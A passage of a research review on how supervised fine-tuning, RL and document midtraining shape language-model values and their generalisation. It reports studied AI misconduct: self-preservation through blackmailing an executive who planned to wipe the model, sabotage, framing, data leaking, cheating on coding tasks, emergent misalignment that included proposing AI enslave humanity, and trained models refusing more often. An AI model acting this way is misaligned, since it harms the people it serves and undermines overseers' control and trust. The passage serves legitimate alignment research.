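| None | 33.8 |
| RL | 43.8 |
| SFT, one correct answer per question, from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 |
| SFT, one correct answer per question, from the RL-trained model | 38.7 |
| SFT, one correct answer per question, 70% RL-trained model and 30% Qwen3-14B | 40.1 |
| SFT, about 138,000 answers, from Qwen3-14B | 36.7 |
| SFT, about 138,000 answers, from the RL-trained model | 43.7 |
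| SFT, about 138,000 answers, 90% RL-trained model and 10% Qwen3-14B | 44.4 |

SFT scored well below RL when it was trained on one answer per question. When it was trained on as many answers as RL had used, it matched RL, and the 90/10 mix scored 0.6 higher. That lead is about one standard error, and Hou and colleagues did not repeat the training runs, so it is safer to conclude that the mix matched RL than that it beat RL. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mix was 50/50, which scored 42.6 to RL's 42.5.

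Much of the original gap came from two of the twelve tests, MMLU-Pro and an extended version of it. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options per question, so guessing should score about 10%. The model trained on single answers from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%, which again suggests that it wasn't giving its answers in a form the scoring could recognise. Without these two tests, RL averages 44.7, that SFT model averages 41.7, and the model trained on the best mix of single answers averages 44.5. For these models, the difference between SFT and RL was largely whether they gave a usable answer to one kind of question.

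To make the larger datasets match RL's total, Hou and colleagues included failed solutions, so about 71% of the demonstrations ended in a wrong answer. Training on them still helped. Two other models graded samples of the failed solutions and rated the working mostly sound in 82% to 91% of cases. When Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 failures with new correct solutions, the score hardly changed (43.4 against 43.7). It would be rash to expect the same with values, because a model learns mostly from the working in a maths solution but largely from the final choice in an example of honest conduct.

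More computation alone does not explain the benefit, since training three times on the 39,623 correct solutions gave worse results than training once on the full set. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, found that eight passes through 2,500 examples worked better than one pass through 20,000. But Hou and colleagues' full set also repeats each question about eight times, with a different solution each time, so both results fit the idea that a model benefits from training on the same question repeatedly, and more so when the solutions vary.

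Some of the questions may also have been too hard to learn from. The RL algorithm in these experiments, GRPO, scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. A model with a 1% chance of success gets a mix of successes and failures about 8% of the time, and one with a 50% chance gets a mix over 99% of the time. RL therefore learns mostly from questions of medium difficulty, without anyone selecting them. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images, attributes part of RL's advantage to this implicit selection and filters SFT data to imitate it. Hou and colleagues found some support for this explanation, since SFT on the roughly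 10,000 questions that the model had solved during RL transferred better than SFT on a larger set that included the unsolved ones.

### Rare methods

Hou and colleagues think more answers help because they contain more ways of solving problems. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each solution, such as modular arithmetic and proof by contradiction, and ended up with 138 methods. When they counted only methods that appeared at least 100 times, larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. Models trained on the larger datasets also used rare methods more often on questions outside mathematics.

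To check whether the training data was the cause, they trained a model on solutions that used only the common methods. It got an MMLU-Pro question right with a rare method 40 times, compared with 108 times for the model trained on the unfiltered data. This supports their explanation, though rare methods account for a small part of what these models do.

They also prove a version of the claim for a very simple transformer. Each question has $K$ valid methods, one common and the rest rare, and each test question can be solved by only one of them. SFT masters a method if its share of the demonstrations is at least $1/\log K$. If the share is at most $1/K$, the model succeeds no more than half the time. With $K = 1{,}000$, these thresholds are about 14% and 0.1%. RL masters every method because every correct answer earns the same reward.

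The proof is too favorable to RL. In it, RL learns every valid method equally well, but Kirk and colleagues found that RL made outputs less varied. The proof's account of SFT is more plausible and applies directly to preferences. If only one demonstration in a thousand shows the assistant being candid with an auditor, the model may fit the training data very well and still learn little about how to treat auditors.

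### Where the good demonstrations came from

These replies all used training data from models that had already been through RL. Hou and colleagues' best data came mostly from an RL-trained copy of the same model. With the same number of answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, SFT scored only 36.7. The number of correct answers for each question also came from the record of the RL run. Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained with RL on each task. Ren and colleagues used Qwen3-32B and, in a repeat, DeepSeek-R1, both of which their developers had trained with RL.

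Like the results from other models trained on R1's outputs, this result shows that SFT can pass on what RL has found, including abilities that transfer to new tasks. "SFT memorizes" is therefore wrong as a claim about the SFT loss, but these results don't show that SFT could have found the same abilities without RL's exploration.

The RL-trained model may also have been such a good source because it started as the same model that was being fine-tuned. Its solutions were therefore in a familiar style, and SFT on them would have changed the model less. If so, the benefit came more from familiarity than from what the model discovered during RL. SFT on correct answers from the original Qwen2.5-7B would help to separate the two explanations, because those answers would be familiar but wouldn't reflect any RL on these questions. Adding some of Qwen3-14B's less familiar solutions to the mixtures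 helped, which suggests that familiarity isn't the only factor.

Teaching values may depend less on discovery. People can't easily write 138,000 varied solutions in a style that suits a particular model, but they know what admitting a fault to a customer looks like and can describe it in many settings. The need for text that is familiar to the model could be harder to avoid. If demonstrations from a stronger model transfer worse than those from a model's own descendant, demonstrations by people might too, so a developer might do better to have the model write candid replies and keep the good ones.

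## Which values a model infers from examples of behaviour

A preference for cream cheese over Brie could come from a liking for cheap food or for American food. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on conversations in which the assistant shows ambiguous cheese preferences like this one, then tested which broader value the models had picked up.

The researchers trained two copies of one pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, on synthetic documents, with each copy's documents discussing a different model spec (a developer's statement of how a model should behave). They call this stage midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. One spec explained the cheese preferences by the value of affordable, accessible things, and the other by a fondness for American culture. The researchers then used SFT to train both copies on the same cheese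 conversations.

The copies diverged on topics the conversations never mentioned. The first consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

This is the best-controlled demonstration that examples can underspecify a value. The two copies had the same pretraining, demonstrations and loss, so only the documents could have caused the difference between them. In most comparisons of this kind, the training data differ in several ways.

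The cheese conversations still mattered, because models that had the documents and ordinary instruction training, but no cheese examples, showed the values less strongly. Some invented numbers show how the examples could strengthen a value without affecting which value the model favours. Suppose that after the affordability documents, a model assigns a 20% probability to the assistant valuing affordability, 5% to it favouring American things, and 75% to neither. An assistant with either value would pick cream cheese 90% of the time, and one with neither would pick it 50% of the time. After five examples of the assistant picking cream cheese, the probabilities are 69%, 17% and 14%. Both values have become much more likely, but affordability is still four times as likely as favouring American things, as it was before the examples.

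This result is limited because the specs themselves connected the cheeses to the values, so the models did not have to infer from the cheese examples alone that affordability matters. But midtraining uses the same next-token loss on fixed text as SFT, so more supervised learning was enough to settle which values the models inferred. The method has also reduced misbehaviour by agents in staged tests.

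### Narrow examples with broad effects

When developers do not explain the examples, a model can infer an explanation that nobody intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply containing a security flaw. The examples expressed no views on anything except code.

Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* ("Misaligned large language models may spread harm across tasks") reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, whereas the original rarely did. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it proposed that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

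Their controls help to identify the cause. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational. The second control is more informative because the code was still insecure, but providing it helped a student who had asked for an example of a flaw. The models seem to have responded to what the code implied about the assistant, and not just to the code.

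In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and used GPT-4o to write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned in every field, while training on correct ones did not. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

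RL can cause the effect too, so a developer couldn't avoid it just by replacing SFT with RL. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and misalignment spread in many of the fields they tried. A single score per answer contains much less information than a written demonstration, so they infer that the broad change is easy to specify, perhaps because pretraining has already given the model a representation of it.

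### Why the misbehaviour spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for such a representation using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. They named the most effective one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. This supports Marks and colleagues' persona selection model.

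In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models, including some related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had been well behaved. They also searched a million web documents for text that matched the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

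Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think the idea of an evil character explains too little. They averaged the original models' internal representations of the fine-tuning prompts and measured how far 822 test prompts lay from that average. After harmful fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to test prompts that were closer to the average. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged -0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with about -0.07 before fine-tuning.

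That figure probably flatters the method, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each network. But they found the same pattern at many layers, and two of their other results are awkward for the idea of a single evil character:

- Rewriting the training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content the same, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%.
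- In one model trained on bad medical advice, they removed the internal direction associated with misalignment, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%.

They also told ordinary models to act evil, to see what a general change of character would look like. With this prompt, distance from the insecure-code data had almost no relation to harmfulness on average, but the results varied widely between models. For the Olmo model, the correlation was -0.66 with an evil prompt and -0.65 after fine-tuning, so it did not distinguish the effect of the prompt from the effect of fine-tuning.

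The two accounts can be combined. A model might acquire a harmful character and display it mainly in conversations that resemble the training examples that produced it, much as a person might cheat at work but not at home. Li, Dai and colleagues' results do rule out a character that is equally present in all conversations.

### How easily the change reverses

Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to restore a model trained on insecure code. A deep preference for harm would probably have taken more effort to remove.

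Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason to be careful with results like that. They alternated risky and safe financial advice in the training of Qwen2.5-14B. At first, about 40 safe examples realigned the model, and it then stayed aligned even through another round of risky advice. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again.

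Their study used one base model and did not retest Wang and colleagues' data, but it shows that the effect of a feature as superficial as length can look like a lasting change in values. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but Rao and colleagues also found that it was not much more likely to help with harmful requests on a standard test. This would be odd if fine-tuning had simply given it a general preference for causing harm.

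### Training on one value at a time

Training a model on one good value can also shift its other values, and emergent misalignment is a dramatic case of the same effect. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured this systematically in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained separate copies of a model on each of 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and not moralising. They then tested how far each copy had moved on all the other values.

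They did this with two Olmo and two Qwen base models, using SFT and DPO. For SFT, they generated 5,000 demonstrations of each value. For DPO, they took 4,000 pairs per value from existing preference datasets, which had enough suitable pairs for only 49 of the values.

Each test scenario set two values against each other, so that the model could act on only one. In one scenario, a gardener with no time to check local advice demands a definite answer about whether to prune roses before a frost. A confident answer would respect the request, but it might claim more certainty than anyone has. Another language model scored how well each response fitted a given value.

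If $a$ is the average score for a value before training and $a'$ is the score afterwards, the effect is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model scores 0.40 for resisting the opinion of a crowd, and 0.55 after training on honest creative feedback. It has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so $G$ is 0.25. If the score had instead fallen to 0.30, the model would have lost 0.10 of its original 0.40, and $G$ would be -0.25.

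Training a model on one value also had large effects on others. For the smaller Qwen model trained with DPO, the average effect on the trained value was 0.33, and the average size of the effect on other values was 0.18. Some side effects were harmful, and in the worst case a model lost 79% of its original score on another value. Liu and colleagues cite a related finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that models trained to be warmer became more sycophantic and less accurate.

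These side effects are hard to predict from descriptions of the values. Liu and colleagues used a standard measure of similarity in meaning to compare the descriptions of each pair of values, and the scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with the actual spillover. Comparing the model's internal activity worked much better, with a correlation of about 0.45. For each value, they took the difference between the model's average activity on responses that supported the value and on responses that opposed it, then measured how similar these differences were for each pair of values.

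A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings, so a developer could use similarity to choose which side effects to test for, but not to skip the tests. Similarity can't explain some of the variation because it is the same in both directions, while training on value A can affect value B more than training on B affects A.

SFT and DPO spread values in different patterns. Liu and colleagues correlated the complete tables of effects from different training runs. The correlation was 0.87 to 0.94 between two models trained with the same method, even across model families and sizes, but 0.58 to 0.69 between an SFT run and a DPO run, even for the same base model. So the side effects varied more with the training method than with the model.

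This doesn't show that the loss caused the difference. The SFT demonstrations came from a model instructed to put one value above everything else, whereas the DPO pairs came from general datasets. SFT also started from a raw pretrained model, while DPO started from one that had already learned to follow instructions. Learning to hold a conversation could itself shift several values at once.

### Values and surface features

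Choices that reflect a value can also fit a much more trivial explanation. Suppose a patient always chooses doctors who explain the treatment options, even when this means a longer wait, and all of these doctors happen to work in family medicine. An assistant that has seen these choices could learn either that the patient cares about explanations or that the patient likes family doctors.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests this by showing a model a series of choices by one user in which a moral value and a superficial feature always go together. For example, the user might always prefer an AI tool that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that is fair and uses informal language. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose a tool that avoids harm but uses informal language or one that is fair but uses formal language.

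Nine models chose the option with the user's preferred value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The number of examples (5, 20 or 40) made almost no difference, and telling the models to look for the deeper value raised the rate only to 33%.

Ashkinaze and colleagues put these examples in the prompt and did not fine-tune the models, so the result does not measure what SFT teaches. It also does not measure a model's own preferences, because the models were predicting someone else's choices. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which is now old.

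The low score does not strictly mean the model was mistaken either, because both readings fit the user's choices perfectly. A person might also guess that someone who has picked formal language forty times likes formal language. People confirmed that the options expressed the intended values, but they did not attempt the same prediction from unlabelled examples, so there is no human score for comparison.

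Examples in a prompt can have different effects from examples in training. When Li, Dai and colleagues put eight harmful replies in the prompt, harmfulness tended to rise with distance from the insecure-code data, the opposite of what they found after fine-tuning on that data. The prompt and the fine-tuning data contained different examples, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to assume the 30% figure applies to SFT.

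The ambiguity does carry over to fine-tuning, since a set of demonstrations could also pair every candid reply with formal language. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest fine-tuning as future work. A simple experiment would train a model on examples in which candour and formal language go together, then test it on cases that separate them. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models which values the options expressed, the models matched users to options accurately, so the difficulty seems to lie in inferring the value. The varied examples and worked reasoning that helped in Lin and colleagues' card game might help here too.

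### From questionnaires to everyday conflicts

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) wrote 594 statements expressing ten basic values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as achievement, security and benevolence. Models rated how much each statement motivated them, from 1 to 6. For each value, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a model to answer 1 to that value's statements and keep its original ratings for the rest. Because each example answer was a single digit, there was almost no wording or style to copy.

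On new statements about the target value, ratings fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, while ratings for other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6. These results show generalisation within one format. The transfer test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone recently out of debt has refused a struggling friend a large loan. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the writer.

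The score rises when probability moves towards the expected verdict and falls when it moves towards the opposite one, with half credit for a neutral verdict. For example, if the chance of blaming the loan-refuser rises from 30% to 40% and the chance of excusing them falls from 60% to 50%, the gain is 10 + 10 = 20%, although only 10 points of probability have moved.

| Model | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
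| Falcon3 7B | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | -3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.5 | 0.3 |

The figures are average gains in percent. For Qwen, SFT had about the same effect as moving 9 percentage points of probability from one verdict to its opposite. This effect is modest but hard to explain as imitation of form, because digits on a questionnaire share no wording with judgements about loans and friendships. The comparison with copies trained on unchanged ratings also makes the questionnaire format alone an unlikely cause. DPO did much worse, but it was trained on pairs of written statements instead of ratings, which may explain the difference.

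Transfer failed for conformity in all three models, where ratings fell as intended but the verdicts moved slightly the wrong way. Nie and colleagues noticed that the conformity statements were mostly about following rules and showing restraint, whereas statements for other values described things to do. When they had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity statements in more active terms, the average effect became positive in every model. Rewriting three other values in more passive terms weakened their effects, and for universalism in Qwen the effect went from 14.6% to -11.8%.

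The rewrites may have changed more than the tone. One original statement expressed self-direction by describing "establishing my own goals" in education as motivating. Its rewrite described clear personal goals as important for motivation, which loses much of the idea of choosing for oneself. Either way, a developer who trains a model on a value's name and a few descriptions can't assume that the model will apply the value as intended.

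Nie and colleagues also tested the models in text adventure games that reward reaching goals. Copies trained to care less about achievement scored lower in all three cases, so the training affected the models' actions as well as their opinions. Training copies to care less about power had mixed results, perhaps because the training statements described legitimate influence while the games recorded ruthless behaviour.

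### When a shift in behaviour amounts to a preference

Most of these experiments measure averages, such as how often a model picks the cheaper item, gives a harmful answer or blames the writer of a post. If the average changes on many unfamiliar topics, the model's behaviour has shifted broadly. To have a coherent preference, the model should also choose the same way when irrelevant details change, and its choices should be consistent with one another. For example, if it puts honesty above politeness and politeness above brevity, it should also put honesty above brevity.

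Emergent misalignment does badly on the first requirement. Li, Dai and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight standard test questions, which left the meaning essentially unchanged. They averaged 30 answers to each version, so chance variation between answers should have mostly cancelled out. Even so, harmfulness scores for versions of the same question varied by 51 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. A model with a stable preference for harm should not be so sensitive to random tokens. The study covered only harmful fine-tuning, and good values may be more stable.

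In the cheese experiment, the model leaned the same way on several topics, which is closer to a preference. The experiment does not show how the model would weigh affordability against other concerns, such as a car's safety.

Liu and colleagues' scenarios come closest to testing that, because acting on one value means giving up another. The SFT demonstrations were meant to put the trained value first in every case, but even on that value the average effect was only 26% to 42% of the possible gain. The test also has only five or six scenarios for each pair of values, which is too few to establish whether a model's rankings are consistent with each other.

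One experiment by Liu and colleagues connects coherent values with consistency in conversation. They trained 64 copies of a Qwen model on different sets of six values. They then inserted into the conversation a reply that violated one of the values, as if the model had written it, and followed it with a generic request to say more. Models whose six values had more similar internal representations were more likely to return to their trained behaviour, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the written descriptions of the values did not predict this reliably. All 64 copies were trained with DPO, so it remains to be seen whether values taught by SFT would show the same pattern.

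## Whether trained values hold when a model acts under pressure

A model loses nothing by choosing the honest answer in a written dilemma, so developers also need to know how it will behave as an agent with tools, a goal and something to gain by misbehaving. They study this with honeypot evaluations, which are staged scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. In the best-known scenario, the model handles a company's email and finds messages showing that an executive called Kyle is about to have the model wiped and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair unless he cancels the plan.

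Anthropic reported in 2025 that models from across the industry, including its own, sometimes did things like this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix the problem. Most of the experiments used ordinary SFT on chats or documents and varied only the content, so they directly test what the examples need to contain.

### Refusals with and without reasons

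Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three honeypots, which gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime. On average, the model misbehaved 22% of the time.

The first attempt was to train on temptations much like those in the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. Another language model discarded every response in which the assistant gave in. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts reduced misconduct only to 15%.

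They then generated new responses with instructions added to the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). These instructions told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. Before training, the researchers deleted the instructions and kept the responses. The assistant still refused in every example, but was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. Training on responses generated with the best version of the instructions reduced misconduct to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

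Two of the training transcripts show the difference. In one, generated without extra instructions, an assistant that assesses damaged fishing boats writes at length about its goals and then rejects sabotage in a single sentence about its integrity. In the other, an assistant could alter performance data in its own favour. It calls the comparison unfair, lists why falsifying the data would be wrong, and plans to object openly.

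The argument about decisive tokens may explain why the plain refusals taught so little. The transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens, and perhaps only a few of those determined whether the assistant gave in. Sonnet 4 already resisted most temptations, so it would probably have given many of the filtered responses anyway. Ethical reasoning adds many tokens that depend on why the assistant refuses. Kutasov and colleagues did not test this explanation, though, and the added instructions may have changed other things, such as how readily the assistant deferred to people.

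They also report that telling the assistant to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, and then training it on well-behaved responses, reduced misconduct further. That makes sense if demonstrations are most informative when motives conflict, because an assistant that behaves well after being told to be ruthless can't be doing so out of obedience.

### Advice to people in dilemmas

Training on near-copies of a test makes the test less useful, so Kutasov and colleagues built a dataset in which the assistant advises users on their ethical dilemmas and faces no temptation itself. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to cut more of the network's capacity without human approval. The assistant suggests ways to respond faster, but leaves the people responsible for the grid to set the limit.

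| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Approximate tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals of similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of such refusals | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on the best refusals, with about a twenty-eighth as much data. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. The advice conversations had no tools and no threat to the assistant, so the improvement can't be explained by a habit tied to the honeypots' wording or format.

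The two tasks were related, however. To create the dilemmas, Kutasov and colleagues described the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action in the model's own interest. They then asked Claude for relevant principles from its constitution and built scenarios to test those principles. The format was new, but they had chosen the moral subject matter with this kind of failure in mind.

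The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step, Claude reread each response alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it more closely. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, barely better than with no training. Leaving out a different step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised misconduct only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

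The failures and successes all came from SFT on fixed examples, so the training method can't explain the difference between 19% and 1%. Kutasov and colleagues also report similar results from using the same kinds of prompts in RL with suitable rewards. In these experiments, whether a value carried over depended on how fully the examples expressed it, so knowing only that a model was trained with SFT on demonstrations isn't enough to predict the result.

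Training a model on near-copies of a test can improve its result on that test without making it behave well in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial temptations, and its blackmail rate fell close to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

### Documents about how the model behaves

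Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the original misconduct came from pretraining. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tool use. When a model trained this way is given a dramatic scenario involving emails, it may treat the prompt as the start of a story and do what fictional AIs tend to do. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. This result also fits the persona selection model, since a different name makes it less clear which character the AI should play.

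Training on different stories might help correct the problem if stories helped cause it. Kutasov and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning, which resembles the midtraining in the cheese experiment. They trained a base model on generated articles and stories about how a model behaves and why, then gave it a small amount of general chat training. Some documents were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts that discussed Claude's constitution. Others were stories that showed AIs acting well and narrated their thoughts and reasons. None of the stories targeted blackmail.

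With a large set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The 65% is higher than Sonnet 4's 22% because it comes from a different training setup and covers only blackmail. The rate kept falling as the set grew to about 350 million tokens. A model that still blackmails someone in almost one trial in five has not acquired a reliable value, but the improvement came from text that contained neither the test situation nor demonstrations in chat format.

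The researchers also rewrote the documents as chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers. Models learned the facts of the constitution better from the documents than from the chats. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar claims in chat format may teach a model that its character makes things up, much as Schulman argued that demonstrations of unknown facts teach a model to bluff. The gap between the two formats was smaller on open-ended questions about values, which depend more on conduct than recall.

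The models did not fully adopt the character. They answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this difference remained even in Opus 4.5. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model simply becomes whichever persona its training describes.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether later RL would erase the effect, using four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only general SFT, and the others had the constitutional documents followed by general SFT, SFT on harmless behaviour, or SFT on conversations about the model's values. All four then had the same RL. The benefits of the documents and the high-quality conversations survived, and scores on the alignment tests continued to improve. But that RL rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. RL that rewards only solving a problem would be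 a harder test.

During RL, adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to safety conversations also made honeypot scores improve faster, even though the model never needed the tools. Safety training without tools may leave a model unprepared for settings that have them, a problem similar to the one with Sokoban instructions that never varied.

### Documents followed by demonstrations

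Li and colleagues, who ran the cheese experiment, also tested model spec midtraining on agents. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two open-weight Qwen models on documents about the spec, then on single-turn chats that followed it. In the test, the model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and had a chance to leak data or put an employee in danger.

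| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chats | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents and chats together worked much better than training on either alone. The model seems to have learned from the documents what the chats were examples of, as in the cheese experiment. Adding documents to the chats helped Qwen2.5, the older model, the most.

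The advantage of training on documents shrank as the number of chats grew. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of chats from 1,250 to 80,000. With documents, the models needed about 10 to 60 times fewer chats to reach the same misconduct rate, depending on the model and on whether the chats included reasoning. But at the highest volumes, Qwen3 trained only on chats with reasoning also came close to zero misconduct, so good demonstrations may be enough without the documents, at least on this test. The test cannot distinguish the two methods once both score near zero, and the comparison across data volumes used only one training run per setting.

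The spec's content also affected the results. Models trained on a spec that contained only rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify causing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases, compared with 12% when the spec had more detailed rules and 2% when it explained the values behind the rules. Both additions reduced misconduct overall, so the results support explaining the values but don't count against detailed rules.

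### A large set of stories that made little difference

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026 by Korbak and colleagues, reported much less encouraging results. It tested whether training on documents about well-behaved AIs would still affect a model after training for reasoning. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AIs face a temptation and choose well. They trained a second copy on documents in which the AIs choose badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

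On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on examples of well-behaved AIs did best and the one trained on examples of misbehaving AIs did worst, as expected. On chats further from the documents, the two kinds of training usually had similar effects, and both copies did at least as well as the one with no documents. On agent tests, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly, and some individual results reversed the expected order. For example, the copy trained on misbehavior did better than the one trained on good behavior on a benchmark of concern for human well-being.

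The amount of text can't explain why Anthropic's documents worked better, since both companies used hundreds of millions of tokens and Li and colleagues used far fewer. Nor can the presence of reasons alone, because OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. There are at least three other differences:

- **Content.** OpenAI's documents came from an existing dataset and repeated one basic situation, an AI choosing between a good and a bad action. Anthropic's covered a particular model's whole character in many kinds of text, and Claude reviewed and rewrote the documents.
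- **Later training.** Li and colleagues followed the documents with chats that put the same values into practice, and Kutasov and colleagues used general chats and sometimes RL for harmlessness. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training in order to isolate the documents' effect, and its RL gave correct answers priority.
- **Tests.** OpenAI's agent tests looked for covert rule-breaking and for cheating on impossible coding tasks. Kutasov and colleagues tested for blackmail, sabotage and framing, and they say explicitly that they don't expect their methods to stop a model from cheating when its RL environments encourage it.

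The two companies' results disagree partly because their tests differed. Both tested for blackmail, and training on documents helped in both cases. OpenAI counted its blackmail scenario as a chat test, and the copy trained on good examples clearly did better on it. The results conflict most over whether the effect extends to other kinds of misconduct. Nobody has yet run Anthropic's documents through OpenAI's training and tests, or the reverse.

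OpenAI suggests that documents about misaligned AIs may make alignment failures more salient to a model, which could help it learn good conduct during RL. That would explain why good and bad examples had similar effects. If so, the model did not learn its values from the characters' choices in these documents.

### Reinforcement learning for good conduct

RL can also teach good conduct that generalises beyond the situations used in training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, replaced 5% of the data in an OpenAI model's RL with conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations covered fields including health, law and engineering, and the reward favoured responses that showed the trait being tested. A comparison model was trained from the same starting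 point with the same amount of computation, but only on the standard data.

The new model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment, safety and health, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and so were three of the declines. In a stricter experiment, the special data covered only health, but performance still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and the share of impossible coding tasks on which the model cheated fell from 86.4% to 60.0%. OpenAI's documents had produced no such average improvement on agent tests.

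Jagadeesh and colleagues also used the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness. This produced no significant improvement on ten representative tests, while the original reward had significantly improved results on seven of them. Exposure to ethically difficult conversations was therefore not enough. The model also had to learn which of its responses were better, much as Sonnet 4 needed good advice as well as good questions.

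The trained model also refused more often. Refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests. Refusing more can raise a model's safety score even if its judgement hasn't improved. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

The researchers also put the models under pressure by telling them to play a doctor who gives misleading advice. Across five tests of health and mental health, the comparison model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models responded about equally to a prompt that asked for careful, helpful advice, so the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

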